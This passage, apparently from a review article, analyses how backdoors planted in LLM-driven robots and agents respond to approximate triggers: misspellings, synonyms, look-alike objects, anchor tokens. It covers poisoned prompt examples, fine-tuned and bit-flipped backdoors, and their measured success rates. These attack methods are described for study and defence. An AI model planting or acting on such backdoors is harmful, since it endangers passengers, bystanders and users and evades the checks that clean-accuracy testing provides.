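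"Slower" isn't a clean test of meaning either, because it shares its first four letters with "slowly". The evidence that the backdoor responds to meaning alone therefore comes only from "tardily", a word few passengers would use, which was probably tested in 20 runs.

The test was also fairly easy because the trained triggers and the test words were all close neighbours in an embedding. Liu and colleagues didn't collect the phrases that people use when they want a car to slow down. "Take it easy", "ease off a bit" and "there's no rush" might all be further from "slowly" than "tardily" is, and someone in a car is much more likely to say them.

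The 83% average for the four spellings could also hide large differences between them. If each spelling had 20 runs, the backdoor worked in about 66 of 80. Three spellings at 100% and one at 30% would give the same average. "Slow" may have raised the average, because it is a correct word that people often use to mean "slowly". If "slow" and "slo" worked every time, then "sloly" and "lowly" together worked only 65% of the time. Results for each spelling would show whether the backdoor works with typing errors in general or mainly with "slow".

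Some of the success may also have come from the ordinary meaning of the words rather than the backdoor. If the planted function was the slow-down function from the paper's driving example, even a model given clean examples might have called it for "slow" or "slower".

The most serious gap is that there are no results for unrelated and opposite words, so nobody can calculate selectivity for the Jetbot. The closest substitute is the false activation rate from the paper's main experiments, which used other agents.

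### Results with trained words on other agents

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on ProgPrompt (the household robot), VoxPoser (the robot arm) and four image tasks in Visual Programming. The commands with a trigger used the exact words the backdoor was trained on. In the table, the second clean accuracy figure is for the backdoored agent.

| Agent and task | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, with backdoor (%) | Attack success (%) | False activation (%) |
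|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household chores | 18 | 16 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| VoxPoser, moving objects | 66.7 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 |
| Visual Programming, image pairs | 62.4 | 61.9 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Visual Programming, questions about one image | 50.5 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 7.1 |
| Visual Programming, image editing | 66.4 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 10.9 |
| Visual Programming, object tagging | 77.6 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 9.4 |

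Misspelled triggers worked about as often on the Jetbot (83%) as correctly spelled ones did on the household robot (82.5%). The two systems are too different to compare directly, but results vary enough among tasks that a ten-point drop on one task may not mean much. The household robot completed only 16% of its ordinary chores, yet it carried out the attacker's action in 82.5% of triggered runs, perhaps because throwing away a phone takes fewer steps than most chores.

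False activation stayed between 6.7% and 10.9%. If the Jetbot's model behaved similarly, it rarely wrote the planted call without some prompting, so its success rates of 75% to 85% mean it was responding to something in the approximate words. This is the best argument that the Jetbot result is real, but it assumes that a rate from kitchens and photographs also applies to a toy car, and some of the counts behind it look small. VoxPoser's figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if each came from 30 trials. If so, its false activation rate means that two of 30 programs contained the planted call.

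The innocent explanation is also less plausible for the household robot. Its trigger words were "put", "give" and "set", while the planted function was for entering a room. "Give me the banana" doesn't suggest that function in the way that "slower" suggests a slow-down function, so the model must have learned the link from the poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues didn't try "hand", "pass" or "bring" on this robot, where a success would have been much easier to interpret.

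On the image pairs, Liu and colleagues used prompts with eight examples and varied the number poisoned from one to all eight. Attack success and false activation both rose as more examples were poisoned. They attribute the false activations to a shortage of clean examples, which makes sense because a model that sees only poisoned examples can't learn from them when to leave out the extra call. They ran the word tests only with half the examples poisoned. With a higher share, "slower" would probably trigger the attack more often, but "quickly" might too, so both results would be needed to interpret the improvement.

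The wording of the examples mattered more than either. When Liu and colleagues drew eight examples at random from their original pool, without the rounds of revision by other language models, attack success on the image pairs fell from 90.5% to 20.6%, and false activation rose slightly to 12.0%. With only 8.6 points between the two rates, the model had barely learned the rule for the exact trigger words. The tolerance for "slower" was therefore found with one carefully tuned prompt, and a different prompt with the same trigger words could behave quite differently.

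On the image pairs, Gemini had a higher attack success rate than GPT-3.5-turbo but twice as many false activations. The gap between Gemini's two rates (94.3% and 19.0%) was 75.3 points, compared with 81.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini was better at learning from examples and so gave too much weight to the poisoned ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a stronger model might either extend the hidden rule to more synonyms or be better at recognizing that it applies only to a few particular words.

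### "Strong generalization" and trigger sensitivity

In their 2026 survey of robot security, Huang and colleagues write that the contextual backdoor study shows "strong generalization under fuzzy trigger conditions", but they add no new data. For text triggers, their description is based on the Jetbot results, which cover four near spellings that averaged 83% and two near-synonyms.

Later in the same survey, Huang and colleagues list trigger sensitivity among the unsolved problems of backdoor attacks on robots. They write that activation "depends heavily on the precise formatting of textual prompts" and that tokens with similar meanings may set off a backdoor by accident. They cite no experiment for either point and don't explain how the warning fits with their earlier praise.

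The two parts of the warning can both be true, although they seem to conflict because a backdoor that needs precise wording shouldn't fire on synonyms. They can be true of different backdoors, since even a single attack's results on the image pairs differed between 20.6% and 90.5% depending on how it was prepared. They can also be true of the same backdoor if it responds to many similar words, but unreliably. The 75% success rate for "tardily" fits this, though "strong" somewhat overstates that result because its interval reaches down to 53%.

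Huang and colleagues also describe research in which robots without a backdoor react differently to commands that mean the same thing, such as "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table". If rewording can disrupt normal behaviour, some of the effect of an approximate trigger will come from the rewording itself. This is another reason to measure clean accuracy separately for each word, as Liu and colleagues did for "tardily" and "slower". For the misspellings, they say only that clean accuracy stayed high.

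### Newer models and other agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the word tests on a model from 2025 or 2026. The figures from Liu and colleagues come from their August 2024 version, and a journal version followed in 2025. Other studies of robots and agents have mostly examined different questions about wording, and none of the agents described below is known to write programs as the Jetbot's model did.

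The most recent robot experiment, by Xie and Wei-Kocsis, tested only the exact trigger phrase, "robot car". In their training data, a clean example reads "Move the car forward" and its poisoned counterpart reads "Move the robot car forward", so the model learned that "car" alone should have no effect. It may have learned to respond to the whole phrase or only to "robot". A command to move the robot forward would help distinguish these possibilities, and one with "robot vehicle" would test a synonym, but Xie and Wei-Kocsis report results for neither.

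*BEAT* tested changes in wording by having GPT rewrite the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) while keeping the meaning and the trigger object the same. An agent trained with the original prompt still carried out the attack in 65.9% of trials, which *BEAT* describes as a slight drop. It scored 0.924 out of 1 for recognizing when to activate, on a measure that penalizes both missed triggers and false alarms. So at least one backdoor in a model's weights doesn't depend on precise formatting. The result may not apply to the contextual attack, where the backdoor is in the prompt, because rewriting the prompt could change the poisoned examples.

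Jiao and colleagues attacked language models that make driving and household decisions. In one attack, the trigger is a whole scene described in text, such as a grey trash bin ahead of the car. They observed that a poisoned model might also misbehave in similar scenes, so they added "boundary" examples, in which they changed the scene slightly and kept the decision safe. The scene attacks succeeded in 65% to 90% of cases. The need for boundary examples suggests that a backdoor added by fine-tuning spreads to some similar descriptions by default, and that an attacker has to do extra work to stop it. This is weaker evidence about backdoors that rely on a dozen examples in a prompt.

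AgentPoison works more like the contextual attack, because it poisons a store of examples that an agent searches before each task. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) says it is designed so that only prompts with the precise trigger token retrieve the malicious examples, but this account is second-hand and gives no error rate. A misspelling could also matter at this retrieval step, since "sloly" would have to retrieve the poisoned examples before the model could respond to them. The Jetbot's prompt already contained its poisoned examples, so its results can't show how often retrieval would fail.

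*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that best fills the gap in the Jetbot test. Its attack, which Huang and colleagues call Robo-Troj, targets household robots whose language model writes a list of actions, such as finding an apple and picking it up. The attacker leaves the main model clean and poisons a small set of learned values that goes in front of each command. The trigger is a word added to the command, often an invented word with no synonyms. The paper reports no results for misspellings, but it does report how often the robot's planner responded to words that had never been triggers.

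Words outside the trigger set produced the malicious plan 71.6% of the time when the set contained ten words, some taken from earlier studies and the rest picked at random. The weakest of those ten triggers produced it 86.7% of the time, only about 15 points more. When an optimization procedure chose the ten triggers, words outside the set produced the malicious plan just 2.5% of the time, and the weakest trigger produced it 97.5% of the time. These tests used GPT2-Large, which is very old and small by current standards, so the exact numbers probably won't hold for newer models.

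Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the planner couldn't learn any feature shared by the hand-picked words, so it learned to treat any word in the trigger's position as a trigger. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rate for other words fell to 40.3% with twenty hand-picked triggers, which should have had at least as strong an effect as ten.

The planner with ten hand-picked triggers also had a clean accuracy of 97.1%. Testing only ordinary commands would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because those commands had no extra word at the end. Adding almost any word there usually made the planner's output malicious.

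The false activation rates of Liu and colleagues could have the same limitation, because they come from commands with no trigger word, not from commands with a harmless word in the trigger's place. A low rate on "stop before the bus" doesn't rule out a high one on "stop cheerfully before the bus". However, the Jetbot's triggers shared a meaning, unlike the hand-picked words in *MuTRAP*, and that should have made it easier for the model to learn something narrower than "any adverb".

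## Different objects, images and viewing conditions

Swapping a labrador for a terrier can't alter the program, because the language model finishes writing it before the camera picks up either dog. A change in the passenger's wording, such as "slower" instead of "slowly", may alter it. The trained trigger for this half of the attack is the category name in the planted function, such as "dog", and every object that the detector puts in that category matches it exactly. Liu and colleagues likewise note that any object of the right category can activate the harmful branch in their design, because the branch is part of the code.

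The detector determines how wide the category is. Detectors usually give each guess a confidence score and report only guesses above a cut-off. A detector with a low cut-off may report a fox as a dog, and raising the cut-off may make it miss a real dog at dusk. Installing a different detector would change the set of objects that activate the backdoor, even if nobody changed the prompt or the planted function.

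The planted code can also search for something narrower than a category. In the household tests, the visual trigger was a blue cellphone on a coffee table, and the infected robot threw the phone in the bin. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the function looked for any phone or only a blue one. The function may not have used an image, because this robot's ordinary programs check a record of the simulated room, where a phone would appear by name. If the planted function did the same, the 82.5% attack success rate on that robot is little evidence of how well it could recognize phones.

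### Kites, balloons and faces

Liu and colleagues tried other visual triggers on the image-pair task. In this task, software answers a question about two pictures, and a successful attack replaces the answer. They planted one backdoor for "kite" and another for "balloon", and tested each with its own object. They then tested the kite backdoor with five different kite images. The dog figures come from their main experiment on the same task.

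| Visual trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | False activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 61.9 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Kite | 60.0 | 84.8 | 4.8 |
| Balloon | 62.8 | 86.7 | 8.6 |
| Five kite images, average | – | 86.9 | – |

The separate kite and balloon tests show that an attacker can choose the category of object that triggers the backdoor. This is expected from the design, since changing the category takes little more than changing a word in the planted function. The tests don't show that a backdoor generalizes from one category to another, because nobody tested the kite backdoor on a balloon.

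The differences among the three objects are probably noise. The language model writes its programs without access to the picture, so the object should not affect the false activation rate, yet that rate ranged from 4.8% to 9.5%. The gap in attack success between the dog and the kite is 5.7 points, only slightly larger than that 4.7-point range.

The five kite images provide evidence about generalization. Success averaged 86.9% across them, slightly above the 84.8% from the first kite test, so changing the picture did not measurably reduce it. If every success came through the planted function, the detector found the kite in at least 86.9% of the programs that checked for one.

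Five images are very few, though, and Liu and colleagues give only the average. They report no test of objects that look like kites, such as parachutes, hang-gliders or large birds. The false activation rate doesn't show how often such objects would activate the backdoor, because it concerns commands without a trigger word. Testing this would require pairing a trigger word with a picture of a parachute, for example, and would measure the detector's mistakes rather than the language model's.

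Their privacy attack used a much broader category as its trigger, human faces. The function planted on the Jetbot sent any image containing a face to the attacker, and it worked in 90% of trials. Anyone who walks past can set it off, so the attacker need not place anything in the scene. Liu and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran or how many people took part.

### Trials on real vehicles

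In the Jetbot trials, the car had to keep to its lane, follow another car and park, with a different command for each task. The trigger was a 122 by 173 millimetre picture that the researchers call "helmet dog". They ran each task 20 times with the picture and 20 times without it. Every run took place in the daytime and used a command containing a trigger word. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

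| Task | Ordinary failure | Failed without the picture | Attack succeeded with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane | Leaving the lane | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Following a car | Hitting the car in front | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Parking | Failing to park properly | 5 of 20 (25%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

Altogether, the car failed in 14 of 60 runs without the picture, and the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 with it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14% to 35% and 86% to 98%, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

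It is less certain that the dog in the picture caused the change in the car's behavior. Liu and colleagues report no runs with a picture of something else, and none in which a car with a clean prompt drove past the dog. Any picture beside a toy road might confuse software that steers by camera. Liu and colleagues placed the dog outside the lanes to avoid interfering with the car's perception, which makes such confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. The shutdown attack on the same car is better evidence, since a distracting picture wouldn't switch off the motors.

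These trials don't test other dogs either, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the code on the vehicles searched for dogs in general or only for this picture. The trials do show that one picture kept working while the car turned, drove straight and parked, which must have changed the picture's distance and angle from the camera. The car was moving at 1 km/h, so the camera also had plenty of time to detect the picture.

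The full-size trial was harder for the detector. Liu and colleagues used a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle on a closed road, with cardboard boxes next to the lane as obstacles. GPT-3.5-turbo turned the command "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box" into calls to the vehicle's driving functions. The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with an A4 picture of the same dog in place, and stopped in time in every run without it.

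Liu and colleagues used the vehicle's camera records to trace the two failed attacks to the detector, which missed the picture because of distance and angle. This is the study's clearest case of the detector limiting the attack, because its misses account for every failure. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for eight successes is about 49% to 94%, and the apparent drop from the Jetbot's 95% could easily be chance. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle started warning and braking, but only in the last half-second.

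A moving vehicle gives the detector many chances. If the planted function checks n camera images, and the detector has a chance p of finding the object in each, the chance that it finds the object at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has a 10% chance of detecting a picture in each image, independently of the others, it has about a 79% chance of detecting it at least once in 15 images. The real figure would be lower, because consecutive images are nearly alike and a bad angle can spoil all of them. But a detector that usually misses a picture at a given distance may still detect it once during an approach, and one detection is enough if the function then turns the car towards the picture.

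False detections add up in the same way. If the images are again treated as independent, a detector that wrongly reports a dog in 0.5% of images has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 200 images. A backdoor could therefore fire on a drive with no dog if the passenger had used a trigger word. The ten full-size runs without the picture produced no collisions, but a closed road with a few boxes contains little that a detector could mistake for a dog. Even on that road, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 28%.

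Nobody has tested a code-driven agent's visual trigger at night, in rain or at a series of measured distances. Such a test would take fairly little work, because a researcher could run the planted function on recorded camera images, without the language model, and count how often the detector reports the object.

### Agents that choose actions directly from images

The agents in *BEAT* have no separate detector, so the weights of the vision-language model have to encode both the ability to recognize the object and the harmful response.

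The researchers used two simulated home environments, OmniGibson and ALFRED. In OmniGibson the trigger was a kitchen knife, which the backdoored agent was meant to put on the sofa. In ALFRED it was a vase, which the agent was meant to drop on the floor. For training, they placed the knife in 16 positions and the vase in 33. They then evaluated each agent on 100 new scenarios with the trigger object and 100 without it.

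The researchers also compared two ways of planting the backdoor. One trained the model on an ordinary mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The other added a second stage, which used paired images with and without the trigger object to train the model to prefer the harmful action when the object was present and the normal action when it was absent.

| Environment and model | Attack success, mixture only (%) | False activation, mixture only (%) | Attack success, with pairs (%) | False activation, with pairs (%) |
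|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson, Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.6 | 7.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| OmniGibson, InternVL3-8B | 46.5 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| ALFRED, Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.2 | 22.5 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFRED, InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 0.0 |

In the last row, InternVL3 trained on the ordinary mixture produced the backdoor's reasoning in 81.3% of runs with no vase in view, and completed the attack in 69.0% of runs with a vase present. The two rates measure different events, since a completed attack takes several correct actions after activation, but the high rate without a vase shows that the model barely learned to limit the backdoor to scenes with one.

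Training on pairs removed the false activations in all four cases and raised attack success by 12 to 30 points. Finding no false activations in 100 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The researchers could not apply the second stage to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support this kind of training with images. With the mixture alone, GPT-4o's false activation rates were 10.0% in OmniGibson and 19.5% in ALFRED.

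The researchers also trained Qwen2-VL on the pairs without the first stage. The model had no false activations and almost always recognized the right moment to activate. But it completed the attack in only 58.1% to 67.6% of scenarios, depending on the amount of poisoned data, and its success on ordinary chores fell to 3% or 4%. The pairs taught it when to switch behaviour, but it needed the first stage's ordinary examples to learn how to carry out either kind of task.

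*BEAT* varies the viewpoint in its training and test scenes, but it does not report results by angle or distance, and it has no separate lighting test. It comes closest to a controlled change in a test that put knives in unusual settings absent from training (bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways). In those settings, the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks.

That result is probably less impressive than it looks. OmniGibson draws a box with an identifier around each relevant object in the image, and the agent's commands use identifiers such as "9.refrigerator". If the knife's identifier also contained its name, the model could have read the word "knife" instead of recognizing the object. The researchers acknowledge that the boxes make detection easier.

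ALFRED's images had no boxes, and most failed attacks there failed because the backdoor did not activate. One cause was that the vase was small or partly hidden, similar to the cause of the misses on the full-size vehicle. The researchers also show three images in which the backdoor activated, one with only part of a vase visible and two with several vases of different designs. These are selected examples without a success rate, so they show only that such activation is possible.

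As with the kites, the main omission is results for look-alikes, such as scissors in place of the knife or a jug in place of the vase. The zero false activation rates come from scenes without the trigger object.

### Red mugs and orange mugs

In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested look-alikes of the trigger, a red mug, on vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction directly into numbers that control a robot's movements. They planted the backdoor by flipping 68 bits in a model's stored weights, with no retraining. The attack aimed only to make a simulated robot arm fail at its task. Across two models and four sets of tasks, attack success was 90% to 100%, measured mainly by how much the trigger reduced the arm's normal success rate.

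The detailed tests used one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT. Each row gives the range of task success over several rotations, with the mug both upright and upside down. A low figure means the backdoor was active.

| Mug in the scene | Colour used when planting? | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Red (the trigger) | Yes | 0–1.9 |
| Orange | Yes, as a harmless object | 64.9–82.9 |
| Purple | No | 80.6–93.5 |
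| Yellow | Yes, as a harmless object | 92.2–98.2 |
| Green | Yes, as a harmless object | 94.5–97.7 |
| Blue | Yes, as a harmless object | 94.9–99.1 |
| Cyan | No | 96.8–99.1 |

Before the attack, the arm succeeded in about 98% of runs with harmless extra objects in the scene. After it, the arm failed in 17% to 35% of runs with an orange mug, even though the researchers had chosen the altered bits partly to keep such objects from having an effect. Of the colours held back for testing, purple caused failures in 7% to 19% of runs and cyan caused almost none. The response seems to weaken as the colour moves away from red. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the orange mug caused failures because its colour is similar, and the purple result fits that explanation.

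Shape also mattered. When other red objects replaced the red mug, the arm succeeded in 81% to 100% of runs, compared with none with the red mug. Task success was about 95% with a blue mug next to a red box or capsule, so the backdoor responded to a red mug rather than to a mug and a separate red object. The mug's position mattered less, with task success below 10% at all eight positions. Halving the mug's size lowered attack success from 90.2% to 81.0%.

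A planted function that searched for "mug" would treat a red mug and a blue one identically if the detector labelled both correctly. The altered model's response varied by degree, and the attacker had some control over it. For each scene used to choose the bits, Zhao and colleagues prepared 24 versions containing the trigger and 63 containing only harmless objects, many of which shared its colour or shape. Their results therefore show how narrow an attacker can make a visual backdoor and when other things still set it off, but not how broad the backdoor would be without that effort. Any failure also counts as a success for the attack, so an orange mug needs only to disturb the arm enough to make it drop something. Making the arm carry out a chosen action would probably require a stronger response.

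Some other experiments on these models change the trigger object without testing whether the backdoor responds to approximate triggers. *AttackVLA* (2025) uses a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container, which appears to show again, as the kite and the balloon did, that attackers can choose their object. *BadVLA* (2025) mainly uses a coloured patch in the camera image. Its attack still had some effect when the patch covered only 1% of the image, and the patch's position made little difference. These results show tolerance only if the same backdoored model was tested on sizes and positions that were absent from its training.

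*BadVLA* also warns that everyday objects might act as triggers without anyone intending it. The orange mug is slight evidence of this, since it disrupted up to a third of runs despite being on the attacker's list of harmless objects. It is hard to predict how far accidental activation extends. *Lilith* (2026), which studies how image backdoors respond to new forms of their trigger, says earlier work had shown that a backdoor can be activated without an exact copy of its trigger, but not which properties of a model allow an unfamiliar trigger to work.

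## Why a backdoor responds to inputs it was not trained on

The detector determines which dogs set off the planted function, but nothing as definite determines whether "slower" counts as "slowly". Liu and colleagues measured how often the attack worked with new words, but they did not measure what happened inside the model that wrote the car's programs.

The available explanations come from research on how models learn from examples, how they process misspelled words and how backdoors in weights recognize their triggers. None of that research used a code-driven agent.

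### Several rules fit the same examples

In the vehicle tests, the attacker had three trigger words, and six of the prompt's twelve examples were poisoned, or about two per word if each word had an equal share. The model had to infer from these examples when a program should include the planted call. The examples fit equally well with including it after "slowly", "gradually" or "carefully", after any word about careful motion, or after any word ending in "-ly".

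Probability theory offers a way to think about this, although nobody has shown that GPT-3.5-turbo works this way. If D stands for the examples and R₁ and R₂ for two rules, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] × [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)]

The last factor compares how well the two rules predict the examples. When both rules predict the examples equally well, this factor equals 1 and the prompt doesn't change the odds between them. The outcome then depends on whatever bias the model acquired in its original training.

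The chance that the backdoor fires on a new word is the combined weight of the rules that cover that word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 30% of the weight to a rule covering only the three trained triggers, 50% to one covering words for careful motion, and 20% to one covering words that end in "-ly". The backdoor would fire every time on "slowly", which is a trained trigger, half the time on "slower", and 20% of the time on "cheerfully". A backdoor can therefore be reliable on its trained triggers but erratic on similar words.

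Only near misses, meaning clean examples that resemble triggered ones, can separate the three rules. One command in Liu and colleagues' pool of examples tells the car to turn right and stop in front of a tree. It contains no adverb, so all three rules predict an ordinary program, and fifty more commands like it wouldn't help separate them. A clean example containing "cheerfully" would count against the "-ly" rule, and one containing "quickly" would count against a rule about speed in general. The boundary examples that Jiao and colleagues added to their fine-tuning data served the same purpose for scenes.

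The Jetbot results rule out very few explanations. "Slower" worked well as a trigger without ending in "-ly", so that ending can't be the whole explanation. But a rule about speed would explain this result just as well as a rule about slowness.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested which feature GPT-3 models used when two features of the text in a prompt predicted the labels equally well. The models had clear biases, and they strongly tended to label texts by sentiment rather than by surface features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction, or using labels with a relevant meaning, could change which feature they used, but strong biases were hard to overcome. A model with these biases would probably learn a rule about the meaning of "slowly" more readily than one about its last two letters. Labelling texts is a much simpler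 task than writing programs, though, so this is only weak evidence about the Jetbot.

*ICLShield* (2025) proposes a "dual-learning hypothesis" to explain how the hidden rule and the ordinary task can coexist in one prompt. Under this hypothesis, a model simultaneously infers a task concept θ₁ and an attack concept θ₂ from poisoned demonstrations, each with its own output distribution, P(y | x, θ₁) and P(y | x, θ₂). If this is right, clean accuracy stays high because the attack concept doesn't replace the task concept. The hypothesis is an assumption with some experimental support, and it doesn't predict which concept would determine the program when a passenger says "slower".

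### How a model processes misspellings and synonyms

A language model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers that each adjust them. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) points out that typing errors change the tokens. "Slowly" and "sloly" may therefore enter the model as quite different vectors.

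The model can repair some of this damage. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words that a model normally handles as single tokens and broke them up, either by splitting them at random into two to five pieces or by adding typos. It then decoded the model's internal state at each layer to check whether that state matched the original word. For both kinds of damage, the share of words recovered began to rise after the fourth layer and peaked at about the sixteenth or seventeenth.

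*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how a model combines the pieces of a word. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text, carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The MLP, the layer's other main part, processes each position separately and combines that signal with the last piece. The study covered only words that also exist as single tokens, so it is not known whether rare words and names, which have no single-token form, go through the same steps.

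If GPT-3.5-turbo similarly corrected misspellings internally, its later layers would have represented "sloly" much like "slowly", and any rule about "slowly" could then have applied. Earlier work cited in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found that larger models handle typing errors better. If newer models correct spelling better, they might respond more often to misspelled triggers, though nobody has tested this.

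Synonyms have a different explanation. A model learns its vectors by predicting text, so words that appear in similar sentences tend to end up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A rule tied to the vector for "slowly" will probably extend, to some degree, to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. However, if similar vectors explain why synonyms set off a backdoor, then some opposites whose vectors are also similar, such as "quickly", should set it off too.

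Liu and colleagues chose their test words using vectors from a different model than the one that wrote the car's programs, and they don't report similarity scores alongside the success rates. Even with those scores, two new words would be too few to show that words closer to the trigger work better.

### Random pieces of a trigger

Backdoors in weights are easier to study because researchers can train many of them and examine the results. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to answer any prompt containing a trigger with one fixed, hostile sentence. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. For each number of tokens from zero to five, the team drew 100 random selections of that many tokens from the trigger and measured how often each selection set off the backdoor on new prompts.

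A single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, about half the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size or fine-tuning method. The three models also come from different companies, so the comparison can hardly isolate the effect of size.

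The small model's average activation rate of one half may reflect one very effective token and several weak ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, a random draw picks a bar two times in five, so the bar would produce a 40% activation rate if it always worked and the other tokens never did. The 100 draws also repeat each of the trigger's five single-token pieces about twenty times, so they give a precise estimate for this trigger but little idea of how another would behave.

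The team also reports, without giving rates, that some models responded to triggers with a similar meaning. In a second task, they trained models to write insecure code when an eight-token trigger appeared. This task is closer to the contextual attack, but the activation rates they plot for partial triggers come from the fixed-sentence task.

### One citation, two anchor tokens

An anchor token is the single piece of a longer trigger that a model has actually learned to respond to. For the small Gemma model, the vertical bar was an anchor token. The most detailed evidence about anchor tokens comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint.

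Lelle trained adapters, the kind of add-on weights that Xie and Wei-Kocsis poisoned in their robot, to classify prompts as harmless or as "prompt injections" (text that tries to hijack a language model). The main base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The training data contained 546 clean examples plus poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was a malicious prompt labeled "harmless" and preceded by a citation of section 3.2 of RFC 8472, part of a numbered series of documents that includes many internet standards. After training, Lelle put other phrases in front of malicious test prompts and counted how many of the prompts the adapter labeled harmless.

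The anchor token was "RFC", although Lelle had expected the model to learn the form of the citation, an authority's name followed by a numbered section. After training on 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of the same form to other technical standards did so only 17% of the time. RFC citations without a section still triggered it 90% of the time, while a section number with no mention of an RFC did so 5% of the time.

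Lelle then trained adapters for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, and more Qwen adapters on a differently worded trigger. The table gives average attack success for adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples. The ranges cover two Llama adapters and three Qwen adapters. The table leaves out a third Llama adapter that learned the backdoor poorly, with about 30% success on the exact trigger.

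| Text in front of the malicious prompt | Qwen, RFC trigger (%) | Llama, RFC trigger (%) | Qwen, differently worded trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trained trigger | 100 | 90–97 | 72–90 |
| Another RFC citation, with a section | 92 | 21–26 | 1–3 |
| An RFC citation, no section | 81 | 22–27 | 1–3 |
| Another technical standard, with a section | 20 | 43–48 | 0–2 |
| Another technical standard, no section | 16 | 54–59 | 1–3 |
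| A law or regulation | 3 | 45–48 | 0–2 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 19–22 | 1–2 |

Llama's anchor token was "per", the first word of the citation it was trained on. The 16 test phrases that started with those letters triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time on average, compared with 6% to 10% for the other 25. The results are hard to explain as a response to RFC citations, since other standards and even laws worked better.

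One of the random phrases began with "perfunctory", and it worked 85% to 90% of the time. Although that word is unrelated to "per", Llama's tokenizer splits it into pieces, and the first is the same "per" token. The trained citation in capital letters, starting with "PER", worked only 5% to 8% of the time, even though a person would read "PER" and "per" as the same word. Lelle tested only one phrase of each sort, but both results are what a backdoor tied to one particular token would produce.

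A backdoor generalizes according to the features the model learned, which may not match what people consider similar. Even models trained on identical data can learn different features. A list of phrases that look similar to a person, or that set off a backdoor in another model, is therefore an unreliable guide to what will set off this one.

The differently worded trigger was about twice as long as the RFC citation and consisted mostly of common English words. It worked less reliably, and no group of phrases other than its own variants set off the backdoor more than 3% of the time. In one of the three adapters, changing the code at the end of the phrase and replacing the verb with a synonym each lowered the success rate from 82% to 78%. Putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Lelle concludes that the model had learned several tokens together.

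The synonym result is limited evidence that the backdoor responds to meaning, because the rest of the phrase was unchanged and the model may not have needed the verb. Replacing the verb with an unrelated one would have tested this. The Qwen backdoor also remained fully effective when the whole RFC citation was in lower case, but that version kept the original document and section numbers, so it doesn't prove that "rfc" alone would have worked.

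Lelle can't explain what determines a model's anchor. One suggestion is that a model relies on a rare token such as "RFC" because it is distinctive, and needs a longer stretch of text when there isn't one. This fits the two Qwen triggers but not Llama, which had the same rare token available and responded to a common word instead. Differences between the tokenizers may have contributed, and so may the position of "per", which comes first. Until someone explains how anchors arise, nobody can predict a backdoor's approximate triggers from its trained trigger.

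The number of poisoned examples also affects how broadly a backdoor responds. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact citation triggered the backdoor 53% of the time on one Qwen adapter, and other RFC citations did so 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first nearly memorizes the exact phrase, then relies more on the anchor token as training strengthens the backdoor. The trend isn't smooth, since other RFC citations did relatively better with 15 examples than with 20, and each figure comes from a single adapter. Even so, a backdoor that responds mainly to its exact trigger may do so only because it is weak.

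### Where a model recognizes a trigger

Lelle used causal patching to find out which parts of the Qwen model mattered. This method replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Lelle ran 30 prompts containing the trigger through a clean adapter and saved its internal values. Lelle then ran the same prompts through the poisoned adapter, substituting the clean values for one component in four neighbouring layers at a time.

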